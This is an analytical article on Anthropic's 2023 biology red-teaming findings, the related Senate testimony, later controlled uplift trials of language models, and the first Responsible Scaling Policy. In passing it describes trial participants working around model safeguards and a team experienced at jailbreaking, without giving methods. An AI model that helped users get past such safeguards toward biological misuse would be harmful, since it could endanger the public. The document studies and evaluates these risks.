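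The team asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers vary between tries. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and they answered a few critical ones accurately nearly every time.

"At least some of the time" is a weak standard. A model that answers a question correctly on one try in five has an 89 percent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An expert reading all ten answers can pick out the correct one, but a novice may not be able to. The questions the models nearly always got right are stronger evidence, because a user would not need to recognise the correct answer.

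Gryphon and the developers also compared models over time. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, because models then did not understand the science.

The marking was probably automated, since experts could hardly have marked so many answers by hand. Even if 10,000 was the total for all the questions, 150 hours would have allowed 54 seconds for each answer. Automated marking also fits Anthropic's aim of building tests it could repeat. So many repetitions would have measured the models' performance on those questions precisely, but they could not show whether a dozen or so questions represented the whole subject.

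This comparison may be the basis for Anthropic's remark that it had found "indications" that models became more capable as they got larger. Casagrande described the trend by date and Anthropic by size, and neither published a figure. Casagrande also wrote about "frontier LLMs" in general and had worked with several developers, so some of the results may not be about Claude.

Gryphon later ran a second project for Anthropic, holding workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify which kinds of misuse a developer should prioritize preventing. Anthropic could then train its models not to help with a wider range of threats than weapons alone.

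### What Anthropic told the public and the Senate

According to Anthropic's post, models at the time could sometimes produce accurate, useful and detailed knowledge at an expert level. This happened often in some of the areas studied, but not in most. The company expected access to outside tools to make models even more capable.

Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with using only the internet, and could let them do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects small at the time but growing, and feared that they would become real dangers within two to three years.

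Amodei's written testimony puts several of these points differently.

| Subject | Testimony, 25 July | Post, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| What the models could do | Fill in some of the more difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably" | Sometimes give expert-level knowledge, often in some areas but not in most |
| Standard of comparison | Knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks | What a person could do with internet access alone |
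| Present risk | "the first, nascent signs of risk" | Effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" |
| Reason to expect growth | The general pace of AI progress | Signs that larger models were more capable |
| Purpose or effect of the safeguards | To "ensure" that the deployed system "is not misused in this way" | They "meaningfully reduce" harmful outputs and make misuse harder |

The two descriptions of what the models could do are compatible, because a model that is occasionally expert and often wrong would fill in steps incompletely and unreliably. The testimony emphasises the gaps, while the post emphasises the best answers. The testimony makes a stronger claim about safeguards than the post does, and nothing in the post supports the testimony's word "ensure".

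Amodei's spoken testimony was slightly more dramatic than the written version. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has "signs of danger" where the written text has "signs of risk". Amodei also told the senators that the need for specialised expertise was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks".

By December, people close to the project were giving the same Senate forum different impressions of how close serious danger was. Casagrande had been "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company did not believe available systems posed "an imminent concern". Both thought the serious danger lay with later models.

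### Changes to training and filters

In its post, Anthropic reported two kinds of safeguard that it had already added to its public model. One was a change to training that helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. Amodei identified this method in his testimony as constitutional AI. The other was a set of classifier-based filters.

The filters were meant to exploit the fact that a malicious user needs many correct pieces of information. Suppose a filter has a 70 percent chance of blocking a dangerous answer on each attempt, independently of other attempts, and a task needs five such answers. Someone who asks once for each has a 0.2 percent chance of getting all five (0.3⁵). Someone who can ask ten times for each has an 87 percent chance. A filter that misses some dangerous answers is therefore useful mainly if another system limits repeated attempts. Amodei told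 the senators about such a system, which identified and disrupted users who tried to violate the company's rules.

Anthropic published no measurements of these safeguards. It did not say how much the harmful outputs had fallen, or whether the experts had attacked the model again with the filters on. It also did not say how many legitimate biology questions the safeguards blocked, so needless refusals could account for part of the improvement.

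The safeguards also could not protect anyone from other companies' models. Anthropic warned that if developers openly released sufficiently capable models, malicious users might adapt them. Amodei added that they could also steal a model or build their own. The company therefore urged other developers to do similar testing, and it began a trial of a process for laboratories to disclose such risks and their remedies to one another.

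### The White House commitments and the Senate hearing

The findings came out while the US government was deciding how to oversee AI. On 21 July, four days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Anthropic. One was to carry out "internal and external security testing" of their systems, with biosecurity and cybersecurity named among the main risks. Anthropic had argued for these commitments and presented its biology project as the kind of work they required.

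Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Near the end, he used the biology project as an example. Anthropic had used world-class experts over many months, he said, while another company, which he did not name, had apparently given the same task to graduate students. Both companies could say they had tested their models, so Blumenthal asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers.

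According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise but was wary of fixed requirements. He said the key in biology had been "to have world experts and to zero in on a few things", but other subjects might need something else. He wanted rules that could change when a trusted test was found not to work. In his written testimony, he recommended mandatory safety tests during development and before release, and conceded that rigorous standards could slow AI development substantially.

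Blumenthal also pointed out that AI companies had no duty to report serious problems they discovered to anyone. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour such a duty. Amodei said that Anthropic's disclosure trial was meant to inform other companies more than the public, and that much of this work was voluntary.

At the hearing, the senators accepted the findings without asking how often the model had been wrong or how its answers compared with a web search. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, computer chips and the treatment of overseas workers. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' income.

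Some findings also changed when others repeated them. Blumenthal spoke of an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus" and told the witnesses that they had described such dangers in their testimony. Anthropic's project was about people misusing a model. In his reply, Amodei distinguished that risk from the risk of truly autonomous systems, which he expected to come later.

Anthropic shared more in private, so the people it briefed could judge more than the public could. Amodei testified that the company had briefed people in the US government and at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and he offered a detailed briefing to any interested senator. The public has only Anthropic's word for that reaction, and the reaction doesn't show that anyone briefed had checked the underlying data.

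Casagrande also briefed White House officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him bringing a physical demonstration of what a chatbot had taught its user. This appears to be the same demonstration that Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* dates to 2023 and traces to OpenAI's ChatGPT. If so, it added to official concern about chatbots in general but did not come from the Claude project.

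### What Anthropic kept private

Neither of Anthropic's two accounts gives:

- the number of experts
- the model version
- the questions, or how many there were
- the rules for scoring answers
- scores or error rates, even for broad areas
- results from any comparison group
- the measured effect of the safeguards

Anthropic described the details of its findings as "highly sensitive", and the reason is obvious for some of these items. A malicious reader could learn what to ask from the questions, and where to start from a list of the model's strongest areas. The number of experts would not help an attacker, and an overall error rate would help little. Casagrande disclosed the approximate number of questions and repetitions without revealing the questions themselves, so Anthropic could safely have published more about its methods than it did. No standard for openly reporting chemical and biological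 evaluations existed in 2023; *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposed one in 2025.

The secrecy became a problem once other people began to rely on the findings. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a blogger known as 1a3orn checked the biology citations in a policy paper about openly released models. Anthropic's statements were the best evidence the blogger found, but they depended on data that nobody outside the company could see and on the company's own interpretation of it.

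This is slightly overstated, because Gryphon's staff had done much of the work and officials had heard some of the details. But Gryphon was Anthropic's contractor, and no independent group is known to have repeated the tests. The field also had few alternatives to Gryphon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists the firm as the outside partner in three of the four red-team studies it compares.

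In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, defended researchers who hold back evidence. The employee said that some of what convinced those researchers could help an attacker, so the public case will always look weaker than the private one, but admitted that outsiders can't correct someone who has misread secret evidence. A reply argued that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach", and that it should explain what evidence would change its mind and pay trusted critics to work with it.

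Anthropic also had a stake in the results. It sold Claude, and evidence of danger strengthened the case for the rules that Amodei was recommending that same day. A well-funded company could meet strict testing requirements more easily than a small competitor or a developer of open models. The finding also made the technology look impressive, since only a capable model can be dangerous in this way. But the project gave Congress a reason to restrict Anthropic's own product, and a company concerned only with sales might not have looked for the problem. Because these incentives conflict, they don't show that the findings were exaggerated, but they do make independent checks more valuable.

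Anthropic called for national security evaluations by new, impartial third parties able to protect sensitive information, and offered to support these groups. It was also forming a new research team that a former British government official would lead, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. These plans were for future tests, and when Semafor asked about the original findings in November 2023, the company declined to comment further.

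### Why such tests are hard to run

Anthropic itself questioned how reliable such results were. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), which Ganguli and three Anthropic colleagues published ten weeks after the biology post, listed six kinds of evaluation, roughly from easiest to hardest. It ranked expert red teaming for national security fourth, as harder than crowdworker tests.

Anthropic described red teaming as "more art than science". Experts try to draw out worrying behaviour, but they follow no standard process, so one project's results are hard to compare with another's. If a second team found more dangerous answers in a later model, the model might be more capable, or the team might be better at asking. Fixed questions like Gryphon's reduce this problem and free-form probing does not, but Anthropic did not say which findings came from which method.

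Some national security testing requires people with security clearances, who may not be allowed to tell the developer what they found. The developer could then learn that a danger exists without learning enough to fix it. Testing may also break the law if a model outputs information that the government controls. Ganguli and colleagues asked for a legal safe harbour that would protect companies doing such tests with governments and third parties to improve safety.

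Turning expert knowledge into automated tests doesn't remove the need for judgment either. The researchers found that trivial formatting changes to a standard multiple-choice test, such as writing the options as (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy by about 5 percent. Some of their models got a perfect score of zero on a test of social bias because they weren't answering the questions, which the researchers discovered after a colleague asked about it. A biology test could mislead in the same way if models refused to answer and the testers mistook the low score for ignorance.

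Anthropic's experience with ARC's audit showed that using outsiders has drawbacks too. ARC withheld some details of its methods from Anthropic to avoid compromising the test. Anthropic had to supply more scientific and engineering help than it had expected, which took staff away from its own evaluations. After reading the final report, Anthropic believed it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the approach. Without the developer's expertise, an independent tester may therefore underestimate a model, but relying on that expertise makes the tester less independent. Anthropic called for third-party testers without settling how to balance independence and expertise.

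### The missing comparison with the internet

Anthropic's most important claim was that a model could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. It introduced the claim with "we think", and in the same post it listed a comparison with a search engine as a "very important experiment" that it still wanted to run. The claim was therefore a judgment based on the experts' work, and nobody had measured the size of the advantage.

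Such a judgment has some value because biosecurity experts can check whether an answer is correct and know which information is hard to find. A model that correctly supplies something even a diligent searcher would miss offers an advantage. Amodei relied on this reasoning in his testimony when he referred to knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks.

Anthropic's early models were trained mostly on web pages and internet books. If Claude's training was similar, much of its biology knowledge was publicly available. The model might have combined scattered facts, worked out something not stated in any single source, or saved the user a long search. These possibilities imply very different levels of risk, and distinguishing them requires a comparison with people using ordinary sources.

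Experts are also poor stand-ins for the people they are worried about, because they know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. A novice might ask worse questions and believe the errors, in which case the project overestimated the danger. But a novice might also gain more than an expert would, by getting explanations of things experts already know.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology, such as web search, already makes possible. The paper finds that most past studies of misuse, in biosecurity and several other fields, had not clearly assessed this risk. Anthropic's project had not either, although the company had identified the gap.

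Better information might not make people more capable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American weapons programmes, told Semafor that biology depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. Anthropic's experts tested what a model could tell someone, but not whether anyone could act on it.

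Peppin and colleagues raised the same objection and concluded in December 2024 that available models posed no immediate risk. But by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its "high risk" level, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. These judgments concerned much more capable models, so they can't confirm what Anthropic believed about its 2023 models.

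Casagrande acknowledged that Gryphon's red-team study could not determine whether the models' knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a language model was a better source than a search engine or a library. Gryphon had since helped the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with a first small comparison. But he wrote that, as of December 2023, nobody had run one large enough to measure how much a model would help.

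## Controlled comparisons and the forecast of two to three years

Anthropic made its forecast without such a comparison. On 25 July 2023, Amodei told senators that "a straightforward extrapolation" from the models of the day to those of two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in every missing step of a biological attack. The next day Anthropic wrote that it expected such risks within "two to three years, rather than five or more". The forecast therefore covers July 2025 to July 2026. Since 2023, several groups have run the comparisons that the biology project lacked, and their results show how much of the forecast came true.

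### What Anthropic predicted

The forecast was conditional. In his written testimony, Amodei warned of the risk "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", and Anthropic's post included the words "if unmitigated". Amodei's spoken version, as Fox News quoted it, left out the condition and went straight from the missing pieces to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". A listener could easily have taken this as a prediction of attacks.

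The forecast applied only if developers did not add safeguards. Anthropic and its main competitors did add them, so a lack of attacks by July 2026 would not refute the forecast. The best evidence comes from tests of models with their safeguards removed, and most of the later trials used such models.

The predictions in the two documents also differ slightly. The testimony is mainly about what information models would be able to provide, and how many more people "could" gain the technical capability for an attack as a result. The post is about what people could do with a model that they could not do with the internet alone. Researchers can test what information a model provides by asking it questions, but to test its effect on people, they have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

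Anthropic never gave a probability for its forecast. "Substantial risk" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent, and something with a 10 percent chance usually does not happen. The later evidence can therefore show whether the feared abilities appeared within two to three years, but not whether Anthropic was right to worry about them.

### The argument from extrapolation

Amodei's testimony contains most of the reasoning, which has five premises:

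1. Some steps towards a biological attack require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and this scarcity protects the public.
2. The models of 2023 could already supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably.
3. AI systems improve at a fast and predictable rate.
4. A model's knowledge of dangerous biology improves along with its general ability.
5. Someone who had all the missing knowledge would be technically capable of carrying out an attack.

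Amodei gave figures only for the rate of progress. He measured an AI system's power roughly as the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these multiply power by about 5.7 (2 × 1.41 × 2) to 20 (5 × 2 × 2) in one year, 32 to 400 in two years, and about 180 to 8,000 in three.

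These figures measure the inputs to training, and Amodei offered no formula for converting them into steps a model could fill in. His only example of a resulting capability was that chatbots now often told good jokes, an idea people had considered absurd two years earlier. He extended the same extrapolation to cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, but described an experiment only for biology.

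Gryphon had found that simulated earlier models did significantly worse on its questions, which gave some support to the link between general ability and dangerous knowledge. But without published scores, outsiders could not see how steep the trend was or how much models still had to learn. The missing steps might also have been the hardest, on which models would improve most slowly.

### Objections and replies

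One objection is that a model adds to the danger only if it gives people more than they could find online. Anthropic accepted this standard in 2023 and used it in its later trials. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a model can do more than a search engine, because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. This is plausible, but only a trial can show how much more a model helps than the internet does.

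Critics also argued that the real obstacle is laboratory skill rather than knowledge. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, defined "real uplift" by skill, requiring that an untrained person become able to perform a complex technical task competently. The pilot had ten participants, too few to measure anything but a very large effect.

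Anthropic suggested in reply that advanced models could put into words some of the know-how that people usually learn by working alongside others. It also cited its own 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people followed fairly basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude had helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, and the company took this as a hint that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many people think. The result doesn't clearly help Anthropic's case, because if beginners do well without a model, the need for hands-on skill offers less protection, but the model also has less to add.

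The remaining objection is that correct answers are not enough to cause harm, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and persistence, and has to avoid being caught. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those attacks was zero.

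Anthropic replied that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology has lowered some material barriers. It also argued that the consequences would be severe enough to justify attention even if they are unlikely. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't support the forecast of two to three years.

### RAND's trial of the models of summer 2023

Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested whether the language models available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. They formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a model that RAND called "LLM A", and the third had the internet and "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for at most 80 hours.

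Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9, then scored them again after a discussion. A plan needed at least 7 to count as satisfactory. The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational feasibility scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology would therefore get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean suits this subject because a plan has to be feasible in both respects to work.

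Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 points, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no plan was satisfactory.

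Twelve plans are too few to detect a small effect. Mouton and colleagues published a test statistic that implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a model. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score to only about 4.3. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models, as the teams were able to use them, did not turn poor plans into workable ones.

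The teams could not use the models freely, however. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The forecast was about models without safeguards, so this trial probably underestimated what such a model could have done in 2023.

RAND added three teams to see how much the members' background mattered. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15, even though both teams had a model. The third team's members were highly experienced with language models, including at jailbreaking them. It had the best score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to careful reading of academic papers. Its plan also did not go through the experts' discussion, which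 had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Gryphon, the firm behind Anthropic's 2023 findings, wrote the five tasks and the scoring rules. The graders did not know which answers came from participants with access to GPT-4.

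| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, but each comparison had only 25 people per group. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. It could easily have missed a moderate one. OpenAI described GPT-4's benefit as mild at most and acknowledged that nobody had established how large a gain would be dangerous.

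The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but this may be because OpenAI had given them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, rather than because of their expertise. Participants worked alone, for no more than five hours, with a model that could not browse the web, so people with more time and better tools might have gained more.

The trial gave some support to the objection about the internet. OpenAI looked through the participants' search histories and found that dangerous information was easier to get online than the company had expected.

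The results of both trials were consistent with Anthropic's judgement in July 2023 that the effect was "likely small today". Neither trial could test the company's claim that the effect was growing fast, because each covered models from a single period.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's own trials began to show gains in 2025. In March, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described small controlled studies in which employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups with either of the two newest Claude models seemed to do better than groups with only the internet. But even the best plan by a participant with a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail.

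Of the experts who separately probed the model, some saw better knowledge of certain subjects, while others thought its plans contained too many critical errors to work. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious beginner through the key practical steps.

The company ran another planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which summarises the model's system card, each group of eight to ten people had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide.

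Anthropic later reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and that their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. This was the clearest gain in planning up to that point. The trial also met the forecast's condition, because the model had no safeguards, and it came two months before the forecast period began. The company's test results contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. However, the groups had only eight to ten people each, so the trial gives only a rough estimate of the gain, and the plans made with Opus 4 still had some critical failures.

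In April 2026, Anthropic used a harder test for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a long laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
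| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be a notable result. A single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so a protocol with four is further from success than it might seem. However, a real attacker would have more than 16 hours to find and correct mistakes.

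The table also shows how rough these measurements are. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours, or by chance. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, which suggests that the biologists were not catching many of its mistakes.

More than a dozen experts also tested Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

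In June 2026, a month before the forecast period ended, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, wrote attack plans. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan. A team's own estimate of how much a model helped is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because people can mistake a fluent answer for a useful one.

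In a separate exercise, six biologists, three of them specialists in the subject, each worked with a language-model expert and Mythos 5 on a harmless research problem. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, which took the pairs 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but no pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would otherwise have won. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

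### Novices at the computer

Since 2023, models have improved most clearly at answering questions. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI showed that on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, models generally scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them within a few years. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). On a virology test by SecureBio that includes images, experts averaged 22 percent, while Anthropic reported 56 percent for Mythos 5.

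These tests measure a model by itself. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use such knowledge by comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

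This result answers the objection about the internet for this kind of task. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so lack of time to search does not by itself explain why the internet-only group failed. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

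### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical skill comes from a randomised controlled trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

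Participants worked alone, without instructions or technical help, on a series of standard laboratory tasks. The main outcome was how many completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who kept up attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

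The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. The gain on the easiest task was significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A comparison limited to them is less reliable because attendance was not randomly assigned.

Because so few people finished, the main result is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that if a model had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

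After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a large one is unlikely for these people and these models.

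The trial gave the tacit-knowledge objection mixed support. More than half of the internet group completed the easiest task, which experts had expected to be difficult for people without a mentor. But fewer than one in ten people in either group completed all three tasks, even with free materials and a fully equipped laboratory. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had made beginners look much more skilled, probably because its procedures were so basic. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

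Experts had expected the models to help much more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, forecasting 30 percent for the internet group and 40 percent for the model group.

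Anthropic helped fund the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so nobody could later replace it with one that better suited the results.

### Why the results disagree

The two large studies of novices gave different results. The lowest plausible gain in the computer study was 2.63-fold, while the highest in the combined laboratory estimate was 2.62-fold. The computer study measured accuracy and the laboratory study measured completion, but the contrast suggests that much of the knowledge a novice gains does not carry over to laboratory work.

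Hong and colleagues' explanation is that experts write the questions in most biology tests, using precise technical terms, while novices may ask worse questions and miss errors in the answers. In one of the core tasks, the models often gave incorrect technical details. People with access to models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones no more often.

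The laboratory trial may also have underestimated what the models could do for skilled users. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image. In a post for METR, a co-author of the trial wrote that many participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that other people could need months to build tools that make it more useful. But within the trial, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at the easiest task.

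The planning trials fall between the two. Participants had to combine many answers into a plan, which is harder than answering separate questions, but nobody had to carry it out. The results also depend heavily on graders' judgement, and Anthropic commissioned all of the recent trials described here. The two novice studies came mostly from outside the AI companies and had many more participants.

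### How the forecast turned out

Anthropic was right about knowledge, though models improved slightly sooner than it forecast. The forecast period began in July 2025, and by then leading models were already beating most specialists on difficult virology questions. Zhang and colleagues showed that beginners could use much of this ability. Anyone who expected the internet to remain nearly as good as a model was wrong about tasks a person can do at a computer.

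The forecast was partly right about planning. RAND found no benefit from the models of 2023, while Anthropic found clear benefits from those of 2025 and 2026. Some of that change reflects better testing conditions, since RAND's teams faced refusals and Anthropic's participants did not. But Amodei had warned that models might fill in all the missing pieces, and in the trials Anthropic published up to June 2026, even biologists using a model without safeguards left critical errors in every plan.

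In the large laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit at most, which is evidence against the forecast at the start of its period. Evidence for the end of the period is thin, because no laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the much stronger models of mid-2026. The forecast also allowed for people with more skill than a complete beginner, and the trial did not include them. A trained biologist could check a model's answers and carry out the work, so the model's errors might be a smaller obstacle.

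The public evidence neither shows nor rules out that, by July 2026, unprotected models could supply everything an attacker lacked. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. The company had identified a real trend and was roughly right about how fast models' knowledge would grow, but it had been too quick to assume that practical capability would keep pace.

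The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect practical capability to grow slowly. After learning the results of Active Site's trial, they predicted that 7 percent of novices with models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11 percent in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a new trial found that 25 percent of people with models succeeded, against 5 percent with only the internet, they would put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.7 percent.

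## How the findings entered the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic acted on its forecast long before anyone could test it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after it published the biology findings. In the policy, Anthropic used the findings to describe the models of the day, define a more dangerous class, and design the test that a model in that class would have to pass before release.

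### The first version

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as devastation on a large scale, such as deaths in the thousands or damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. This excluded most of what crowdworkers had looked for in 2022, such as insults and discrimination.

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

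| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Training to refuse, rules for users, model cards, security against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Security against criminal and terrorist groups, automated detection of misuse, expert red teaming that the model must pass |
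| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The comparison with biosafety is limited because the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover organisms that already exist. Anthropic described its position as "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

A model can be dangerous because people use it or because someone steals it, so each level has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the security measures ready before training a model of that level, and the measures against misuse ready before deploying it. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, calls the pause perhaps the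 most notable part of the policy.

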